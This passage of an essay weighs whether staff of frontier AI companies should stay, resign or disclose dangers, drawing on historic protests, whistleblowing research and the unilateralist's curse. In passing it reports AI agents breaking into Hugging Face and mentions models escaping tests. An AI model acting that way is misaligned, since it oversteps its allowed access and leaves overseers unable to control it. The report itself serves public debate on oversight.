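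| Turner, 2026 | Internal dissent, then resignation | Limits on a Pentagon deal | None on the contract | Rivals had accepted similar terms | 2026 | Weeks |
| Coxon, 2026 | Public resignation | Make researchers demand different conditions | A surge of attention and promises of bills | The AI agents' break-in that July | Not yet | Open |
| Three dismissed OpenAI researchers, 2026 | Contact with outside experts | Help outside oversight, by their account | They lost their jobs | A breach of trust, by OpenAI's account | Not yet | Open |

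### Six conditions for success

Specific, checkable facts helped Pasechnik and Kokotajlo. Vanunu's evidence was at least as good but changed almost nothing. Coxon offered hardly any new facts, yet members of Congress promised bills within two days. Facts seem to matter most when officials have to justify a decision to someone else, as British and American leaders did when they confronted Gorbachev.

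The explanation that best fits the cases is that people changed outcomes when they reached an audience with the power to act. Pasechnik and the atomic scientists of late 1945 reached such an audience, whereas Szilárd's petition did not reach Truman in time. Power was not always enough, because Woodruff, Turner and Mirzayanov all reached people who could have acted but had no duty to. It is also easy to assume in hindsight that anyone who acted had the power to. A fairer test is whether the audience already had both the authority to act and a reason to use it.

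Rare skills mattered less than one might expect, judging by OpenAI's progress after Anthropic's founders left. Rare knowledge mattered more, since few people could have given Britain the information Pasechnik did, while the Soviet Union presumably had other biologists who could run his institute.

The cases give mixed evidence on whether it helps to act before commitments become hard to reverse. The atomic scientists' failure in July 1945 and their success over the following year suggest that it does, but Yonatan Zunger's early objections to Dragonfly failed, and so did Mirzayanov's first article. Kokotajlo succeeded years after OpenAI had adopted its exit contracts, probably because the company lost little by dropping them.

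Acting together worked when the group included most of the people an employer needed. About 91% of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter, while fewer than 5% of Google's signed the one against Maven. The pledge against missile defence money had more signatures than either letter, but few of the signers were people the programme needed.

Stopping work at one organisation achieves less when a rival is ready to take it up, which is why the protest against Dragonfly had a more lasting effect than the one against Maven. Rivals matter less to someone who only wants an employer to change its rules. A rival even helped OpenAI's staff, because Microsoft's offer of jobs made their threat to leave believable.

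The table is too small to support numerical weights for these conditions. It has 22 rows, several of them about the same company, and six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways.

### Why verdicts come late, and how they change

Secrecy caused the longest delays, as with Rotblat's motives and Hall's spying. Governments often know much sooner than the public. Inspectors were checking Pasechnik's account by early 1991, but outsiders could not read David Kelly's history of the inspections until 2002 or the Soviet papers until 2010. Opening an archive does not always help, because some decision-makers, like Stalin, seldom wrote down their reasons.

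Other effects take years because they depend on what people do next, such as Rotblat's work for Pugwash or the founding of Anthropic. More facts emerge over that time, but so do more rival explanations, because many other things happen too. Failure is usually quicker to see, as it was in Vanunu's case.

A verdict can also reverse. The Maven protest looked like a lasting success until Google withdrew its weapons pledge, and Mirzayanov's warning looked almost useless until the Salisbury poisonings. New documents can also change how people understand a case, as Rotblat's archive has done for his motives. Some predictions, such as Parnas's about missile defence software, are never tested.

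Even perfect knowledge of the effects would not settle every argument. If a document proved that the spies had saved the Soviet Union eighteen months, people would still disagree about whether an earlier Soviet bomb made war less likely. Most of the facts about Anthropic's founding are public, but people still disagree about whether it has made the world safer.

Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, raised this problem in discussing *Resignation in Protest*, a study by Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck. In October 1973 the US attorney general, Elliot Richardson, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, resigned rather than dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The next official in line, Robert Bork, dismissed him, but the resignations helped bring about the appointment of a new prosecutor and an impeachment inquiry. Weisband and Franck praised the two men for acting on principle,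 whatever the result. Shapiro doubted that they would have been so generous if they had thought Nixon's fall was a disaster for the country. He also gave credit to Bork, who opposed the dismissal but feared that another resignation would cripple the Justice Department, and who appointed the new prosecutor.

### What protest costs officials

Weisband and Franck's book grew out of the count of resignations Hirschman had described. They classed a resignation as a protest if the official criticised the government, publicly and by name, between six months before leaving and two years after. Shapiro reports that only 8.7% of the American officials who had resigned since 1900 met this test.

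| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigned in protest | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

British ministers who resign normally keep their seats in Parliament, so they still have a platform and a career, while American cabinet members who resign have neither.

These figures measure the harm protest does to the person who protests, not its effect on policy. Shapiro objected that they cannot even show why an official never returned, because the official's party may have lost power or the official may have had enough of government. The two-year limit also leaves out effects that take longer. Under it, Thomas Jefferson would count as a quiet resigner, although he left George Washington's cabinet in 1793 and went on to lead the opposition to victory.

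Newer counts have the same gap. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2022) finds more than a hundred principled resignations in the first Trump administration. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, a list by the campaign group CREW, includes 72 public resignations from the early months of the second administration. *Resign in Protest?* (Feaver, 2017) argues that people who want military officers to resign in protest exaggerate the benefits, a claim that can't be disproved with any of these counts.

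### Who exposes fraud

Researchers know much more about corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud. In 152 cases, someone other than the company's managers or board did. Employees accounted for 17% of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, investors who bet on a falling share price, came next with 14.5%. Auditors exposed 10.5%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%.

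The person who becomes famous for exposing a scandal is not always the one who exposed it first. Dyck and colleagues credit the exposure of the energy company Enron to the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee widely known as the whistleblower.

Money seems to encourage employees to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. In healthcare, where such fraud is common, employees exposed 41% of fraud cases, compared with 14% in other industries. But in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, pushed out or moved to different work.

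The sample leaves out frauds that nobody found and those that insiders stopped early. It may also undercount employees, because some could have secretly tipped off the journalists who got the credit.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) took a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Between 57% and 67% of those sampled had suffered retaliation. Half had first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% had gone outside it by their last report. Every case on the lists had some effect, so the sample can't show how often whistleblowing works.

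### Whether it changes enforcement and conduct

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared American cases of false financial reporting since 2002 with and without a whistleblower. Cases with a whistleblower had larger fines and longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner. An earlier draft, summarised by JD Supra, put the extra penalties at more than $16 billion. But whistleblowers may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would bring heavy penalties anyway. The study also leaves out allegations that regulators decided not to pursue.

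The best evidence that whistleblowing prevents later fraud comes from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older and disabled people. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) examined four groups of lawsuits over false billing. For each group, it used a weighted mix of similar treatments that the lawsuits did not affect to estimate what Medicare would otherwise have spent on the treatment in question. Actual spending over five years was $18.9 billion lower than this estimate, about ten times the $1.9 billion that the defendants paid in settlements. But these were among the largest successful suits, so a typical one probably deters much less.

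Two other studies reached similar results with weaker measures. Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* found that misreporting fell at companies after an employee's allegation, relative to similar companies, and stayed lower for at least two years. The sample was 317 public companies whose employees had complained of retaliation, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, so it leaves out whistleblowers who made no such complaint. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* describes research by Philip Berger and Heemin Lee on more than 1,800 companies around 2010, when Congress introduced rewards for tips to the SEC. A score that uses a company's accounts to estimate its risk of fraud fell by 12% to 22% when companies became subject to reward laws. The score is only a proxy, and nobody knows how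 much actual fraud the laws prevented.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that when court decisions made rewards under the False Claims Act more generous, both the number of suits and the share that ended in a settlement rose. This suggests that the larger rewards did not simply attract worthless complaints.

Research on workplace safety is closer to dangerous technology because it deals with physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American safety rules, had a policy of issuing press releases only for violations with fines above a certain threshold. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, used this policy to compare places that only just received publicity with similar places that did not. Across 554 press releases, tips about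 nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%, and inspections prompted by tips rose by 14%. The increase in tips faded after about six months and appeared mainly where news outlets had covered the release and where unions were strong.

Injury rates also fell over the following two years, though the publicity may have frightened some employers into improving safety without any tip. The paper's total of 144 fewer injuries is doubtful because its published calculation uses a fall of 0.48%, which would give between one and two fewer injuries. The total is right only if the fall was 48%.

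Cheng, Li and Yang report in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* that when several American states limited non-disclosure agreements, inspections prompted by whistleblowers increased compared with other states. This supports Kokotajlo's view that such contracts keep real information from the authorities, at least where an authority is ready to inspect.

### From fraud to legal and disputed dangers

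Some of this should hold for dangerous technology whether or not anyone has broken a law. Employees learn things at work that outsiders would struggle to discover, many suffer for reporting them, and publicity about one case can encourage others to speak.

The estimates of deterrence apply much less well to these cases. In fraud cases, the law already forbids the conduct, investigators can check the bills, and a court can order the company to pay. Pasechnik's case was fairly similar, because his government was secretly breaking a treaty and inspectors could visit the sites. But Parnas and Coxon were judging lawful projects, and other experts disagreed with them. No regulator could have fined anyone for what they described, so their cases have no equivalent to the estimated ten dollars Medicare saved for each dollar recovered.

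False alarms about AI are also harder to identify. Courts and inspectors can reject many mistaken accusations of fraud, but they cannot determine how likely a future AI system is to escape control. A hundred warnings from people with the same training and assumptions may contain little more information than ten.

Researchers also cannot easily repeat these studies for AI. Heese and Leonelli could compare 359 counties, but only a few companies train the most capable models, and news from one quickly affects the others. California's SB 53 makes some AI cases more like fraud cases, because a large developer that ignores its published safety plan is now breaking the law. The findings on enforcement may apply fairly well to an employee who reports such a violation, but much less to one who thinks the plan itself is reckless.

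## Should staff of frontier AI companies stay, leave or disclose?

One resignation hardly slows a frontier AI company, and an ordinary engineer who stays has little influence over what it builds. The choice is harder for people who work on safety or have seen evidence of danger that outsiders lack. In 2025 and 2026 some of them left and urged others to follow, some joined a company because of the danger, and some moved to organisations that check the companies' work. The historical cases suggest which choice suits a given job and audience, but they don't show that any choice is right for everyone.

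### Bengio's appeal to leave

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio addressed researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. He admitted that he had once played down the dangers so that he could keep doing work he loved. He changed his mind when he saw from ChatGPT how far the field had come.

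Bengio told anyone who truly puts safety first that "it is time for you to leave". He thought that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and he did not expect governments to regulate in time. He also rejected the usual reasons for racing, that the United States must beat China and that each company trusts only itself to use the technology well. He did not condemn people who stay, and he accepted that they have "access to vastly more information and resources than the public does" and can do good with them.

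He was also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit laboratory he founded in Montreal in 2025 that aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He therefore stands to benefit if people follow his advice, but LawZero also gives his readers somewhere else to work. Since one departure takes little labour away from a large project, the case for leaving depends heavily on what the person does next.

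Bengio recalled that in 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. He blamed the plan's failure on a race that "neither side would step out of first". A few hundred resignations across several AI companies would not end that kind of race. They could help by making governments or executives more willing to agree on limits, but in the three months after Jacob Coxon's resignation, members of Congress promised bills and Congress set no limits.

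### The case for staying

Joe Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) why he was joining a company he considered dangerous. He had spent about seven years at a foundation that funds AI safety research, and he was going to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He thought that no company had an adequate plan and that a wiser society would stop all of them from building superintelligence for now.

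He mainly argued that a company with the most capable models can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying those models for dangerous behaviour and publishing credible evidence of it. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, because the AI industry seemed worse when he imagined it without the company. But he added that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. Nobody can observe that alternative, and the historical cases don't help, since none involved a company that joined a race to make it safer.

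Carlsmith did not think his decision depended on the answer. He conceded that an employee by default strengthens whatever an institution is already doing, but thought a particular job can have the opposite effect. He was wary of hoping that Anthropic would do the right thing if doing so would cripple its business.

Some insiders have had influence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that racing towards AI that improves itself was risky and that he favoured both voluntary and binding limits, according to Fortune (2026). By the end of November, OpenAI's leaders were proposing limits based on a measure he had suggested. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reports that OpenAI employees' complaints about the company's political activities led to "meaningful clarifications and commitments". But Roy Woodruff at Livermore, Yonatan Zunger at Google and Alex Turner at Google DeepMind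 all had good access, and their superiors went ahead anyway.

The cases probably make staying look less effective than it is, because they leave out objections that managers quietly accepted. Employees can partly correct for this by asking which decisions would have gone differently without them. Someone who can't name any after a year or two has little reason to expect more influence later.

### Would less careful people take over?

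Benton describes safety researchers who fear that if they stop, "other, less conscientious people take their place". This is the problem of George and the chemical weapons factory, and how much weight the fear deserves depends on the job. A careless replacement could make the result worse if the job is to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft or help decide when to release them. An engineer who trains larger models to a manager's specification has fewer chances to be careful, so a replacement would probably make less difference.

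Published career advice makes a similar distinction. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024), from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives its recommendation as "it's complicated". It suggests considering jobs in safety research, governance and security, but advises against most others, including capabilities research, sales and communications, unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders. It also rejects the excuse that someone else would do the harm anyway, because a company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the runner-up. For the same reason, a good safety researcher who leaves is likely to be replaced by someone less good at the job.

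The foundation that employed Carlsmith is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, and one of the foundation's founders is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. 80,000 Hours discloses this, and its advice is not flattering to the companies.

There is no good evidence on how much worse a company becomes when its careful staff leave. Two years after the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, but Anthropic, which had hired one of those leaders, had incidents of its own. Benton thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. A few incidents at each of two companies are not enough data to separate the effect of staff from chance.

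### How the need to stay ahead shapes judgement

Shaya Zarkesh (2026) warned in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that the case for staying can distort people's judgement. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before publishing the letter on 26 November. In Zarkesh's account, staff sincerely believe that their company is more careful than its rivals, so keeping it ahead seems altruistic, and compromises on safety that protect the lead become easier to justify.

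Zarkesh wrote that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see faster progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also removed a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

The reasoning also affects how staff see competitors. The better Anthropic thinks of OpenAI, the harder it is to justify racing against it, so the company has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals. Zarkesh felt the same pressure and only realized how strong it was after leaving.

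The Manhattan Project gives this argument some support, since almost all the scientists kept working after they stopped fearing a German bomb. But the war with Japan gave them a genuine new reason to continue.

Some of the evidence in Zarkesh's letter counts against its argument. The letter credits Anthropic with delaying its next large training run, moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety and letting outside evaluators work inside the company. A company that cared only about its lead would have reason to avoid all three. Zarkesh also doubted that Anthropic could easily trust its competitors, but praised OpenAI for publishing its perplexity scores with no assurance that rivals would do the same. Anthropic published its own scores three days after Zarkesh last updated the letter.

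Anthropic also criticised the measure. Zarkesh had predicted that almost any way of limiting the pace would face reasonable objections, and that even Anthropic might struggle to separate those arguments from its own competitive interests. People who leave have a bias too, because someone who has given up a career and shares has a motive to believe the company was doing harm.

A company's lead over its competitors is useful for safety only if the company can use that time for safety work. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) interprets Anthropic's plan as racing to build the most capable AI it can control, then pausing to use its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Outsiders can't check the figure, but staff who justify their work by the lead should have their own estimate of its length.

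### Benton's move to an evaluator

Benton went to METR because he thought the public could not demand restraint while it could not see the most advanced work. He wrote that a company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". He thought even holding AI progress to its present pace would be an improvement, but he believed that politicians lacked the will and that companies agreeing to restrain themselves together risked breaking antitrust law. He wanted companies to report incidents and near-misses, disclose how fast their models were improving, and let independent assessors check their safety plans.

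METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in suggests that this can be effective, but METR investigated at OpenAI's request and has no power to enter a company that refuses. The inspectors who followed up Vladimir Pasechnik's account of Soviet biological weapons also depended on Moscow's cooperation.

Some former company staff have gone to work for governments, which can give themselves stronger powers. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. These jobs pay less than jobs at the companies. 80,000 Hours also warns that governments and evaluators may worry about a recruit's past, especially if the recruit still owns shares in a company they would be judging in the new job.

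### How AI differs from a weapons project

AI researchers can move openly to a rival company, whereas Joseph Rotblat could not have left Los Alamos for a rival bomb project without becoming a traitor. Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic before he left the industry, according to BNN Bloomberg's *They’re playing with our lives* (2026). Someone can therefore quit one company over safety and continue the race at another, taking useful knowledge along. But because staff can move so freely, managers also have a reason to listen to those they can't easily replace.

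Many employees also own shares in their company, whereas the physicists at Los Alamos had no financial stake in the bomb. Employees receive their shares gradually, which rewards them for staying, and 80,000 Hours reports that some stay longer than they think they should. Readers of Carlsmith's essay disagreed about how much owning shares matters. One Anthropic employee, who had pledged half of their shares to charity, could not recall thinking about the money when arguing for commercially costly measures. Another reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee thought that friends and colleagues distort judgement far more than shares do. This is plausible, and their influence would be just as hard to notice.

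A stolen AI model is also easier to use than a stolen bomb design. The design Klaus Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union probably saved it only a year or two, because it still had to produce plutonium. A trained AI model is a set of files that a thief with suitable chips can run immediately. Stolen research methods mostly help organisations that already have the enormous computing power needed to train the next model. Carlsmith mentions a complaint that Anthropic had changed a security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the model files, though he had not looked into the complaint closely.

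### Is the leverage of leaving shrinking?

AI agents are also starting to do researchers' own work. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. The company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

On 18 November, OpenAI published new estimates of how often coding agents finish tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

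People have to choose the tasks, check the results and redo the failures, so these figures do not mean that agents do 46% of the research. People also still set research priorities and decide whether to deploy a model. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

The effect on leverage depends on how closely agents are tied to the people who use them. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers leave and the company replaces none of them:

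- If people do all the work, output falls by 20%.
- If agents do half the work and need no supervision, output falls by 10%.
- If agents do half the work but each group needs a researcher to direct it, output falls by 20% at first. It recovers to a 10% loss once the other 80 researchers each take on a quarter more agents.

Leaving probably already has less effect for staff whose work AI agents can do, such as monitoring training runs. Staff who do what agents still can't may temporarily have more leverage, because their work limits how fast the rest of the project can move. 80,000 Hours tells company staff that their influence "may disappear soon", which is a reasonable warning, but nobody can give a date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

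Staff may keep the power to disclose for longer than the power to withhold labour. If fewer people supervise more of the research, each of them will be one of the few witnesses to what the AI agents do. They may also see less of it. Coxon testified that people no longer check AI-written code very carefully.

Anyone who plans to use a resignation as leverage therefore has a reason to act early, even though waiting would bring better evidence of the danger.

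### Evidence of danger and instructions for building

When employees disclose evidence of danger, such as a model's escape from a test, a warning that managers ignored or a false claim in a published safety report, other people can respond to it. Britain and the United States did so after Pasechnik described Soviet laboratories. Disclosing a model's files or training methods mainly helps other people build the same thing, as Fuchs's reports did.

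Information that warns the public can also help rivals, because evidence that something dangerous is possible shows them that it can be done. The bombing of Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb would work. Perplexity scores are a more recent example. According to Zarkesh, the scores and how fast they are improving are among the information that frontier AI companies guard most closely. This information could help outsiders judge the pace of AI, but it could also help a competitor see how far behind it is.

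Before disclosing a document, an employee can check whether the recipient needs each detail to judge the danger, and whether a competitor could use it to build a model. The employee can remove details that would help only the competitor. If a detail would help both, a regulator or another authority that can keep it confidential is a better recipient than a newspaper. California's SB 53 also protects some reports to authorities but none to the press.

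Before selling shares to the public, OpenAI and Anthropic must tell investors about their risks, perhaps including existential ones, as Fortune points out. An employee who knows that such a statement is false can also report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission without revealing how any model works.

### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the "unilateralist's curse", a problem that arises when any member of a group can act alone. Suppose ten employees know the same secret, leaking it would be harmful, and each has a 5% chance of mistakenly deciding to leak it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. With 50 employees, it is about 92%.

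In such a group, the person who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefit. A would-be leaker should therefore consider why the others have kept quiet and, if possible, talk to them. If the ten agreed to leak only when at least two of them thought it right, the chance of a harmful leak would fall from 40% to about 9%. Companies face the same problem when they decide whether to build a dangerous system, since the most optimistic company can go ahead while the rest hold back.

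But it can be just as mistaken for everyone to stay silent. If the disclosure should be made and each of the ten has only a 5% chance of making it, there is a 60% chance that nobody will. Requiring two people to agree raises this to 91%. Such low chances are realistic when people could lose their jobs for speaking. For years, none of the people who signed OpenAI's restrictive exit contracts publicly exposed them.

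Colleagues' silence is also weaker evidence than it seems, because ten people who have heard the same reassurance, own the same shares and fear the same managers have not made ten independent judgements. No one can measure the 5% in either calculation for a real company.

The unilateralist's curse matters most for acts that one person can do and nobody can undo. It is a strong argument against releasing model files, but a much weaker one against telling a regulator about a failed test, because the regulator can investigate and reject a mistaken report. It hardly applies to resigning, because that does not commit anyone else to a course of action.

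### Comparing the options

| Option | Can the person reverse it? | Personal cost | Likely audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and object inside | Yes, by leaving or speaking out later | Usually low, but managers may sideline the person | Managers, sometimes the board |
| Stay and speak publicly | Only partly | Apparently low so far for senior staff, less certain for others | Colleagues, press, politicians |
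| Move to an evaluator or government | Mostly | Lower pay, perhaps the loss of shares | Companies, officials, the public |
| Move to a rival | Mostly | Low, sometimes a gain | The new employer |
| Resign publicly | Not easily | Salary, unvested shares, perhaps future jobs | Colleagues, press, politicians |
| Report to an authority | Partly, by correcting the report | Possible retaliation, even where it is illegal | Officials who can investigate |
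| Leak evidence of danger to the press | No | Dismissal, possibly a lawsuit or prosecution | Everyone, including rivals |
| Leak models or methods | No | The same, with prosecution more likely | Anyone able to use them |
| Pledge to act if enough colleagues do | Until enough have signed | Low at first, then shared | Executives |

Reporting to an authority looks best for someone with specific evidence, since officials can check it and a mistaken report does limited damage. It is less useful to someone who thinks the whole AI race is too dangerous, because no authority yet has a duty to rule on that. Such a person might do better to speak publicly, with or without resigning. Raising objections internally first keeps the other options open, although it warns managers, who might restrict the person's access.

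Employees who act together share the burden, but each has to know that the others will join in. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. They thought the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) quotes the letter: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand". But signing did not commit anyone to resign, and by the end of April both Google and OpenAI had accepted broad Pentagon contracts.

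Employees could go further by each pledging to resign if the company trained a model above a certain level without an outside assessment, provided that at least 50 employees made the same pledge. A trusted outsider would keep the names secret until the fiftieth person signed, so nobody would have to take the risk alone. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that a threat of mass departure can work within days, though Microsoft had offered them jobs. There is no public example of frontier AI staff making such a pledge over safety, and the threat will weaken as AI agents take over more of the work.

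One person can also commit in advance to leaving under certain conditions. Carlsmith wrote before starting at Anthropic that losing the freedom to write publicly would be a strong reason to leave. Rotblat, by his own account, left Los Alamos when his reason for joining disappeared. A written list of conditions for leaving would make such a change easier to notice, especially if someone outside the company has a copy. 80,000 Hours also advises staff to keep enough savings, and enough friends outside the company, to be able to quit.
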